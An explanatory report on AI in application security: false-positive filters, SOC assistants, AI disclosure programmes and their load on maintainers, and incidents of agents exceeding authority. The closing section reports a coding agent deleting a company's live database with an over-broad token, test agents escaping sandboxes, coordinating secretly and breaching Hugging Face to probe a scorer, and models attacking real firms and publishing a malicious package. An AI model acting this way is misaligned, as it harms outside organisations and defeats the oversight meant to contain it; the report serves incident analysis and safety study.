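Developers, however, tolerate few false alarms. According to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of testing methods, Google's developers routinely dismissed or disabled tools when more than about 10% of their findings were false. When LLM4PFA used Claude Opus 4, 17% of the findings it kept were false. With GPT-4o, the share was only 7%, but the filter dismissed twice as many real bugs. A company that wants developers to trust its scanner may therefore choose a filter that misses more real bugs.

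The Tencent set may also be easier than ordinary triage, because Du and colleagues left out findings with incomplete code or unresolved disagreements. They put the false-positive rate above 90% when those findings are included, compared with 76% in the test, so a larger share of the findings any filter kept would be false. And if both human reviewers had wrongly dismissed a bug, a model that also dismissed it would have been marked correct.

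### Results on test suites and open-source code

Xiong and Zhang tested agents on the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of small Java programs whose designers planted the flaws and so know which programs are harmless. At least one of four scanners raised an alarm on 98.3% of the harmless programs. SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, cut that share to 6.3% when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

The same agent dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws. It dismissed 1.1% of the database injections but 84.5% of the cases of weak hashing, the use of an outdated method to scramble data such as passwords. It sometimes treated weak hashing findings as advice on good practice. At the accounting company, this agent would probably keep the invoice finding but might dismiss one about badly protected passwords.

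The researchers also took a random sample of 50 findings from real Java projects. An agent called OpenHands, running on GPT-5, removed the highest share of false alarms, 93.3%. The published percentages imply that it removed 28 of 30 false alarms but also dismissed 12 of 18 real flaws. When the same agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, it removed fewer false alarms and dismissed only two real flaws.

The results were much better on 50 findings from C and C++ projects, where SWE-agent dismissed one real flaw out of 28. But at least 12 of the 22 false alarms were warnings that a variable was never used, which a simple search of the code can settle. Two experienced programmers labelled the findings and at first disagreed on seven, so the labels were partly a matter of judgment.

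The share of findings an agent removes does not show how many real flaws it dismissed, which is more important. In a University of Turku master's thesis, *Agentic AI for Autonomous Risk Triage and False Positive Reduction*, Bakane (2025) ran a set of agents on about 1,200 findings from ten deliberately vulnerable applications. The agents marked 376 findings as false. The results chapter gives the average reduction in false positives as 31.34%, while the abstract gives 35.29%. However, the 31.34% is the share of all findings that the agents removed, so an agent that closed 376 findings at random would get nearly the same score. Bakane checked a sample by hand but did not count the real flaws among the findings the agents had closed.

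| Test | False alarms removed | Real flaws dismissed | Cost per finding | Who set the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 | 309 of 328 | 13 of 105 | $0.12 | Tencent's developers and reviewers |
| Tencent, LLM4PFA with GPT-4o | 322 of 328 | 26 of 105 | $0.02 | Tencent's developers and reviewers |
| OWASP Benchmark, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | About 1,220 of 1,303 | 314 of 1,411 | $0.15 | The designers of the test suite |
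| Java projects, OpenHands with GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 | $0.06 | Mostly one of the researchers |
| Java projects, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 | $0.19 | Mostly one of the researchers |
| C and C++ projects, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 22 | 1 of 28 | $0.15 | Two programmers |
| Turku thesis | Not separated from real flaws | Not counted | Not in the results | No full set of labels |

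Some Tencent counts come from rounded percentages and could be off by one or two. Xiong and Zhang published one average cost for each pairing of agent and model, and the table uses these averages for all their tests. Even the highest cost is small compared with paying a developer for ten minutes, so whether a filter is worthwhile probably depends less on the model's price than on the harm from the flaws it dismisses.

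### AI assistance in security operations centres

Security operations centers (SOCs) have a longer history of alert fatigue and face a similar choice. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) notes that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, almost none of which are confirmed as break-ins. First-line analysts must close or escalate each alert, and automated methods have not reliably reduced both missed attacks and needless escalations.

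*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports a field study at a university's SOC. Two researchers worked there as analysts for about 14 months and built an assistant that looks up evidence and drafts a report on each alert. It can't change anything in the SOC's systems. Six experienced analysts then used it on 108 alerts they chose.

At first, the SOC's analysts hardly used the assistant because they couldn't tell whether the model had made up its evidence. The researchers then added automatic screenshots of the pages the assistant had consulted. Use rose from 1.4% of the SOC's alerts in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four, though the researchers also improved the report's layout during that time.

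Analysts used at least part of the draft for 98 of the 108 alerts but agreed with its verdict on only 72. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 concerned a tool that opens a tunnel from a private computer to the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often ran such tools, but the assistant could not look that up.

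These corrections suggest that analysts were paying attention, but nearly all of them lowered an alert's severity rating. The published counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the assistant's "harmless" verdicts. Any attack the assistant missed would most likely be among those 38, and no independent analyst rechecked them. In another case, the assistant invented a suspicious web address, and an analyst discovered this only by asking where the address came from.

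Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time per alert. They timed the assisted work but relied on the analysts' estimates for the work without it. One analyst estimated that a routine alert took 8 minutes by hand and a complex one 20 to 30, and took a median of 20.6 minutes per alert with the assistant. The recorded times include interruptions, so the real saving could be larger, but analysts may have chosen alerts that suited the assistant.

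Banstola and colleagues also describe research by Kramer and colleagues, in which 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. Fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or added errors. When analysts wrote the summaries with a model, they could save effort and produce clearer reports.

Application security reviewers probably also need evidence they can check without repeating the whole investigation, and local knowledge that the agent may be unable to look up. A recorded attack could serve as that evidence, as screenshots did in the SOC.

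The time savings are less likely to carry over to AppSec. A SOC analyst mostly decides whether something bad has already happened, and can close a harmless alert with a short report. An AppSec reviewer decides whether an attack is possible, which may mean reading unfamiliar code, and a real finding leads to a patch that someone has to review. The code usually remains available, though, so a company can retest a closed finding months later, when evidence of a suspicious connection may be gone.

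### GitHub's fourfold fix rate and 1.5 million hours

GitHub's two figures are about fixing findings, not triaging them. In the Help Net Security interview, Marcelo Oliveira said the fourfold rate was relative to "human-only baselines". He did not say which teams made up the baseline, over what period GitHub compared them, or whether both groups had similar findings. A fourfold increase could mean a rise from 2% of the backlog to 8%, or from 20% to 80%. Teams that adopt Autofix may also already care more about their backlog.

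Oliveira also gave no method for the 1.5 million hours, so the number may be based on an assumed saving per fix. Three million fixes at 30 minutes each would give 1.5 million hours, but if each fix actually saved ten minutes, the total would be 500,000. "Security review time" could mean the time to understand a finding, write a fix or check a fix.

An independent study could randomly assign similar projects to work with or without Autofix, starting from a fixed list of findings. It would count only fixes that removed the flaw and separate them from findings that someone had merely closed or reclassified. Oliveira himself recommends that separation, along with steady scanning coverage, for judging whether code is getting safer. The study would also have to record the time everyone spent, including any outside maintainers who received the work, and count time spent on rejected patches and later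 repairs.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

Claims about alert fatigue often mix up four results: fewer alerts, fewer false alerts, less time per alert and less fatigue.

| Source | Fewer alerts | Fewer false alerts | Less time per alert | Less fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Measured | Measured | Estimated | Not measured |
| Xiong and Zhang | Measured | Measured | Not measured for people | Not measured |
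| Bakane | Measured | Not measured separately | Not measured | Not measured |
| Banstola and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Measured against analysts' estimates | Not measured |
| GitHub's claims | Not reported | Not reported | Total hours only, with no method | Not reported |

Improving one measure can make another worse. A filter that removes the easy false alarms leaves the harder findings, so reviewers may spend more time on each alert but less time overall. At Tencent, the findings that every method misjudged were in functions about 96 lines longer than average, so any left for review would take a person longer to read.

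Reviewers who spend less time on each alert can also end up checking it less carefully. Du and colleagues say that a model's explanation cut the time to judge a finding from about ten minutes to about three, and that even inaccurate explanations helped. They describe no test of how many mistakes reviewers made at that speed. Reviewers might have understood the code faster, or they might have shown automation bias by accepting the explanation without checking it.

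None of these sources measured fatigue, although reducing it is a common reason for buying a filter. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists habits that analysts may develop under a constant stream of poor alerts, such as suppressing whole classes of alert or skimming for the ones marked severe. A company could count how often its analysts do these things before and after it installs a filter.

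### How sampling closed findings reveals missed flaws

A wrongly closed finding can stay hidden for a long time. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) explains that a finding marked as false goes on an ignore list, and the scanner stops reporting it. To catch these mistakes, someone has to re-examine a random sample of closed findings.

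For example, in the Tencent test, the filter using Claude Opus 4 closed about 322 findings, 13 of which were real bugs. A random sample of 50 closed findings would contain two real bugs on average, or 4%, which suggests about 13 in all 322. If people had confirmed 92 real bugs among the findings the filter kept, the company could estimate that the filter had caught 92 of 105, or 88%. Checking the sample at ten minutes per finding would take a little over eight hours.

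The estimate is rough, because a sample of that size has about an 11% chance of containing no real flaws. If a company closes 1,000 findings, checks 100 of them and discovers no real flaws, nearly 30 of the 1,000 could still plausibly be real.

The company should also sample each type of flaw separately. An agent like the one in the OWASP Benchmark test could look reliable in a sample made up mostly of database injections even if it dismissed nearly every case of weak hashing. The company might check 5% of its closed injection findings but reread every closed finding about passwords or encryption. If one of those proves real, the company should reopen the others that the agent closed for the same reason.

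Reviewers should judge the sampled findings without seeing the agent's verdict or explanation, and ideally those findings should be mixed with ones the agent kept. Otherwise, reviewers may agree with the agent by default. When they can't settle a case by reading the code, they can try to reproduce the flaw. This audit can't find flaws that the scanner never reported, so the company would also need to run the scanner on code with known flaws.

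## Disclosure programmes and the load on maintainers

A company that dismisses real flaws in its own code eventually suffers the consequences itself. But when an AI company scans someone else's open-source code, even correct findings create work for the maintainers, who have to check each one and fix the flaw. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both started programmes that scan open-source code on a large scale.

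### From a scan to an installed patch

Suppose the search code in the invoice example comes from an open-source library, and an outside company's agent finds the injection flaw there. Somebody first reproduces the attack and checks that nobody has reported the flaw. The company then tells the maintainer privately, so that attackers don't learn of the flaw before users can protect themselves. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure.

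The maintainer repeats the check, writes or accepts a patch, and works out which versions have the flaw. The maintainer also releases a new version and publishes an advisory telling users what was wrong. Customers' invoices stay exposed until engineers at the accounting company notice the new version, test it with their own software and put it into use.

Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), maintainers normally have 90 days before the company makes a flaw public. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. The company includes a suggested patch when its tools produce one, and promises to try to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending a project large numbers of findings.

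Anthropic began its Project Glasswing programme in April 2026. Jim Zemlin, chief executive of the Linux Foundation, a participant, predicted in *Introducing Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI could "dramatically reduce the security burden on maintainers", since the new models could write patches as well as find flaws. Anthropic committed $4 million in donations to open-source organisations and up to $100 million in credits for using its models. The credits pay for scans and suggested patches, but not for maintainers' time.

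### Project Glasswing from May to November

The programme gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic has also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table combines Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, with the May and November versions of a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May text to a mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals. The May figure for reports sent after review comes from subtraction.

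| Stage | Who does the work | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | Six outside security firms (in May, occasionally Anthropic) | 1,752, all rated high or critical by the model | 6,376, of any severity |
| Judged valid | The same reviewers | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after that review | Security firms and Anthropic | 467 | 1,862 |
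| Reported without that review | Anthropic | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known patches | Maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Companies and individuals | Not counted | Not counted |

By May, Anthropic had "disclosed" 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, meaning that it had reported them to maintainers, not that it had made them public. By November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects.

The 90.6% rate applies only to the 1,752 findings that had been reviewed, which were 28% of the 6,202 candidates the model had rated high or critical. It can't be applied to the roughly 16,800 candidates the model had rated lower. Reviewers agreed that the flaw was high or critical in only 62.4% of the cases they read. The November rate of 94.2% covers findings of every severity, so the rise doesn't show that the model became more accurate.

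Anthropic also defines "valid" broadly, counting any finding where the flaw is real, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach that code. Both kinds of finding take a maintainer's time without leading to a new patch.

About five months into the programme, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) raised further doubts by comparing the dashboard with Anthropic's list of individual findings. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the list showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data on vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat the comparison. Inflated ratings matter because maintainers deal with supposedly critical flaws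 first.

### Why few reported flaws have patches

In May, Anthropic knew of patches for 97 of the 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), found this weird and suspected "something fishy about the data". The delay between report and patch explains part of the low share. If a programme sends 100 reports every week and maintainers patch each flaw exactly eight weeks later, only the first two batches will have been patched when the tenth goes out. The patched share at that point is 20%, even though every flaw will eventually be patched.

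Anthropic gave this as one reason for its low share, since most maintainers were still early in their 90 days. It also said it was probably missing patches released without an advisory and was adding reports to an overloaded system.

Timing explains much less of the November result. By then, maintainers had known about the first 1,596 flaws for more than five months. Even if all 629 known patches fixed flaws from that group, they would cover only 39% of it. The real share is probably lower because some patches presumably fix flaws reported later, although duplicates and invalid reports in the group don't need their own patches. Between the two dates, reports increased by about 21 a day and known patches by about three a day.

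Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down to allow time to design patches. Anthropic put the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw at two weeks. That average presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched.

Slower disclosure gives maintainers time to do the work properly, but it leaves users exposed to flaws that an attacker with a similar model could find. It also wastes some of the reviewers' effort, because some flaws are patched before they are reported. Garrity found 18 that were already patched when Anthropic reported them. By November, the outside firms had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than had gone to maintainers after review. Some of these were probably duplicates, but Anthropic says limited capacity is delaying the disclosure of many real flaws.

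Companies that repair their own code have moved faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to open-source projects, where patches usually depend on volunteers working through coordinated disclosure. The companies' flaws may also have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that good findings lead to patches when somebody has the time to write them and is responsible for doing so.

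### Patch the Planet

OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits put more people between the model and the maintainer. According to *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI's June announcement of their joint programme, engineers first ask each project what help it wants. Before a maintainer sees any finding, the engineers reproduce it, compare it with the project's documentation, check that it isn't a duplicate and correct its severity. They also write and test patches, while the maintainers decide what to merge and how to handle disclosure.

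Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that the first week produced 64 pull requests and 51 issues across 19 projects. Maintainers had merged 37 of the pull requests, and 19 of the issues were closed with a fix. These counts exclude flaws that the engineers reported privately and include new tests, scanning tools and ordinary features as well as security patches. The merge rate of 58% after one week therefore can't be compared with Glasswing's 6%.

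The engineers' effort is harder to measure, because Trail of Bits says it cleared the schedules of "dozens" of engineers for the week but doesn't give their total hours. If 24 engineers had each worked 40 hours, the total would be 960 hours, or about 26 per merged pull request. That would overstate the time spent on each patch, because the engineers also built testing tools and investigated flaws that are still private. Even so, they did a lot of work that week, much of which would otherwise have fallen to maintainers or not been done.

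Maintainers also wrote some of the patches. After Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, its maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. A team with time to spare can evidently handle validated reports quickly.

By July, more than 30 projects were taking part. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* describes using OpenAI's model to fuzz zlib, a widely used compression library. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. In a day, the model built fuzzing tools that would have taken a skilled researcher weeks. It found a real crash but did not report it, because programs hardly ever use zlib in the way that causes the crash. Trail of Bits warns that without strict rules for what counts as reportable, an agent produces many confident reports of little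 value.

Maintainers can supply some of those rules. Trail of Bits found that the security documentation of PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects, sharply reduced false positives. Writing such documentation takes time, but a project can do it once, and every scanner that uses it should send better reports.

### curl before and after the reports improved

curl is a program and library for transferring data, used in phones, cars, televisions and most online services. During 2025, it received a stream of AI-written reports about functions that did not exist and code that was harmless. In a talk, Stenberg, in *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, the project's founder and lead developer, put the useful share below one in twenty. The project stopped paying rewards for security reports, known as a bug bounty, at the end of January 2026. Some AI-assisted reports had been valuable even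 then. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections.

The project tried taking reports through GitHub, then returned to HackerOne in March. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), an April blog post, says that junk reports had stopped being a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and nearly all involved AI, but 15% to 16% now described confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI-written reports became common. Many others described ordinary bugs. The bounty ended and the models improved at nearly the same time, so it's hard to say which change mattered more.

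By late May, Stenberg was struggling with the better reports. In *The pressure* (2026), he wrote that the project was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his time on them, and his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. For each report, he had to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the flaw first appeared, write an advisory, and discuss it with the reporter and the rest of the security team. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had already confirmed 12 vulnerabilities, a record for the project.

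More accurate reports can add work. Suppose it takes an hour to check a report and five more to patch and publish a real flaw. At 15 reports a month, of which 5% are real, the team needs about 19 hours. At 30 reports a month, of which 15.5% are real, it needs about 53. If the volume had doubled but accuracy had stayed at 5%, the total would have been about 38 hours, so nearly half the increase comes from the higher accuracy. The hours per report are invented, and Stenberg's account suggests that the real ones are higher.

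The project then closed its security inbox from 1 July to 3 August so that the team could rest (Pinggy, *curl's Summer of Bliss*, 2026). Pinggy blames AI slop and says that fewer than 5% of reports were confirmed, which matches Stenberg's description of the period before the bounty closed but not his April figures. The break protected the team, but anyone who wanted to report a real flaw during it had to wait or go elsewhere.

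Stenberg thinks AI scanners find flaws far better than older analysers did, and scanners other than Mythos had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. He was less impressed by a Mythos scan that somebody with access ran for the project in May. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours of work the curl team accepted only one, of low severity. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives that described limits already explained in curl's documentation.

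Five findings are far too few to contradict the 90.6% in Anthropic's update, but they show why an outside reviewer and a maintainer might disagree about whether a finding is valid. The maintainer knows which behaviour the project has promised and which it has told users to avoid.

### Anthropic's opt-in scanner

By October, Anthropic had decided that human validation was delaying its reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes Anthropic's response, OSS Scanner, which periodically scans projects whose maintainers apply to join. It sends maintainers reports without human review. Each report describes the suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and includes a proposed patch when one is available.

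Maintainers can tell the scanner what to test, how to rate severity and what sort of patch they want. They can also pause the reports or leave the service. Unvalidated reports have no 90-day deadline, but one may start if Anthropic later validates the finding. Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with verified serious reports and have time for more.

Professional testers assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version. They judged 85 suitable for disclosure, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. Anthropic reported these results itself, and they don't cover lower-severity findings or show how long a maintainer would have needed for each one. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose team received Anthropic's reports, said they were as good as people's reports and sometimes better. He especially valued a working exploit, because it lets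 an engineer verify the flaw right away.

Duplicates may be a larger problem in practice. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reports that Anthropic had sent about 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them. Less than a month later, Anthropic's dashboard counted only 3,225. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that many reported findings duplicated the company's other findings and that it had withdrawn others. If the two figures count the same thing, about a third of the reports were duplicates or withdrawn. Trail of Bits considers duplicates the easiest of these problems to solve automatically, so maintainers should not have to remove them.

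The dashboard's explanation also suggests that some maintainers received unreviewed findings without requesting them. Consent is the scanner's main protection against overload, because teams that opt in to raw reports can get them sooner and stop them when they fall behind. Without that choice, maintainers have the same checking to do on somebody else's schedule. Projects had submitted 116 applications to join by the time Anthropic announced the scanner, according to the news site The Hacker News, as cited by Infobae. That suggests real demand, though those teams may have more capacity than most.

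### What Verizon's 43 days measure

A patch protects users only once they install it. Verizon's median of 43 days, cited earlier, measures this last stage, not the time a maintainer takes to write a patch. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) quotes the definition as the "median time elapsed for a vulnerability to be fully patched by detection". This apparently means the time from when an organisation detects the flaw on its systems to when it finishes patching it.

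According to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, 43 days was the median time to patch flaws listed by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. These flaws are unusually urgent because attackers are known to exploit them. The median was 32 days a year earlier. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38%, so the 43 days presumably covers only the flaws they finished patching. The report's incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, before Glasswing began, so AI disclosure programmes did not cause the slowdown.

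*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a different median, nine days from detection to closure. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, which supplied data to Verizon, counts each affected machine separately, and this may explain the difference. If a company patches 90 of its 100 affected servers within nine days and the last one on day 43, the median time per server is at most nine days, but the company takes 43 days to fix the flaw everywhere.

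Qualys also found that the nine-day median held steady while the number of these cases grew from 69 million to 527 million in four years. The share still open after 28 days rose from 27% to 35% in the last of those years. Qualys, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, concludes that companies need automatic patching. The data support the simpler conclusion that IT staff were already falling behind before the disclosure programmes started sending them more patches to install.

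### How much outside review saves

Whether a disclosure programme saves maintainers work depends on how accurate the findings are and who writes the patches. Suppose a volunteer receives 20 reports a month. As in the curl calculation, checking a report takes an hour, and patching a real flaw and publishing the fix takes five more. If outsiders supply a good patch, reviewing and publishing it takes two hours instead of five.

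| Real flaws among 20 reports | Unreviewed reports | Outside review removes false reports | Outside review, with a patch for each flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| 18 | 110 hours | 108 hours | 54 hours |

Outside review removes most of the volunteer's work when nearly all reports are wrong, as at curl in 2025, but saves only two hours out of 110 when 90% are right. As scanners become more accurate, maintainers benefit less from having someone else filter the findings and more from receiving finished patches. Filtering is still useful for assessing severity and removing duplicates, which these figures don't include.

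Even if every flaw came with a patch, a volunteer with 20 hours a month could handle only six of the 18. The other 12 would wait, and another 18 would arrive the next month. Better accuracy cannot solve this, so the programme has to send fewer findings, starting with the most dangerous, or somebody has to pay for more maintainers.

The total should also include the hours of the outside engineers, who have to validate the findings and write the patches. They may take longer than the maintainer would because they don't know the code. Patch the Planet mostly moves work from volunteers to specialists. This helps the volunteers as long as the specialists stay. If they leave after a few weeks, the volunteers are left to maintain both the patches and the new tests.

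Some fixes and tests eliminate later work. If one change to the search library makes every query safe, nobody has to repair the sort option and the export page separately. A test that runs before each merge can stop a flaw from reaching a release, so nobody has to report it, publish an advisory or install an update later. For this reason, curl's maintainers use AI reviewers alongside human review on new pull requests.

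Stenberg asked companies that use curl in their products to buy support contracts, so that the project could pay more developers to share the load. He added that he did not expect anything significant to change.

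## Incidents in which agents exceeded their authority

In several incidents in 2026, agents acted directly on systems they had no permission to touch, and the owners had to deal with the results. In a disclosure programme, by contrast, a maintainer receives reports and decides what happens to the code. Of the four incidents with detailed first-hand accounts, one happened during ordinary software work and three during tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The work in those tests is close to what an AppSec agent does, but the testers had deliberately switched off some of the usual safeguards.

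### PocketOS's deleted database

PocketOS is a small American company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database on 24 April, the date given by the AI Incident Database. A day later, the company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

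The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It found a mismatched credential and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It used a token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to remove the backups too.

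The agent's limits were mostly written rules, and nobody had switched off safeguards for a test. Crane says that both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules should have prevented the deletion. Afterwards, the agent quoted one rule against guessing and another against destructive git commands, which change the stored history of code. Neither rule, as quoted, mentioned databases. The agent's explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model asked to explain itself writes new text that may not match what led to the action.

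The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway eventually recovered it. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, that PocketOS got all its data back.

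Railway's website already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the agent used Railway's API, which deleted data immediately. Railway has now added the same delay to the API and also delays the deletion of backups.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account, while Abdelwahab says that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it far more access than the job needed. Even a narrower token might not have protected the database, because these restrictions limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains has to work on the live site, and if it could also delete storage there, the agent could have done the same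 damage.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published a partly independent account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and did not examine how OpenAI had responded to earlier warnings.

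Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a given program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. It was authorised to attack only that program, and was supposed to work alone and without internet access. A sandbox enforced these restrictions, but the agents could get software packages from an internal server that many of them shared. They misused that server to reach the internet and leave one another messages.

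OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. According to its technical report, the agents also ran without the product's usual instructions or the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI used programs to monitor models' written reasoning during many training runs, but not during these tests.

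Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had done so. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the flags were obtained, so even a successful attack could not have improved the agents' results.

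The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and a limited amount of private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI's chronology gives the details.

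| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the shared messages, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders responsible for the July response did not grasp the significance of the messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network | Responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it |
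| 5 July | Another alert followed the failure of the package server | OpenAI took the server offline and fixed the known weaknesses, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A tool detected unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected them to the break-in on 20 July |

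OpenAI's staff therefore had an alert about this kind of test 22 days before they shut it down. More alerts would not have helped unless somebody had also stopped the agents and kept them stopped.

OpenAI has since strengthened its sandboxes and network controls. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. This rule covers models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The default when responders are unsure is now to pause, which may matter more than the extra monitoring.

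OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one. The claim also doesn't cover how the security team would have responded.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The company had reviewed 141,006 runs and found unauthorised access in six.

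Each model had to break into a simulated network and find a flag. It was told that the network was a simulation without internet access, but its instructions did not limit where it could look. The machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The models had received their normal safety training, but Anthropic deliberately ran them without the classifiers and monitoring it uses for its public products.

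| Model | What it did | Harm | What happened when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, four runs | Attacked a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name | It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data | It recognised this and continued |
| Mythos 5, one run | Published a malicious package in a public library of Python software | The package ran on 15 systems, and stolen credentials opened more of one security company's infrastructure | It considered this, then concluded that it was still in a simulation |
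| An internal research model, one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It gained unauthorised access to the application | It concluded that the company was real and stopped |

The library's automatic security system removed the package after about an hour. Apart from that, the incidents went unnoticed for longer than the one at OpenAI. The earliest dates from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not detected the activity. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July.

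Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This explanation seems right about the missing barrier, but it fits the Opus 4.7 runs less well, since that model continued after recognising that the company was real. Only the newest model stopped, and Anthropic warns against reading this as proof of progress because the models faced different tasks.

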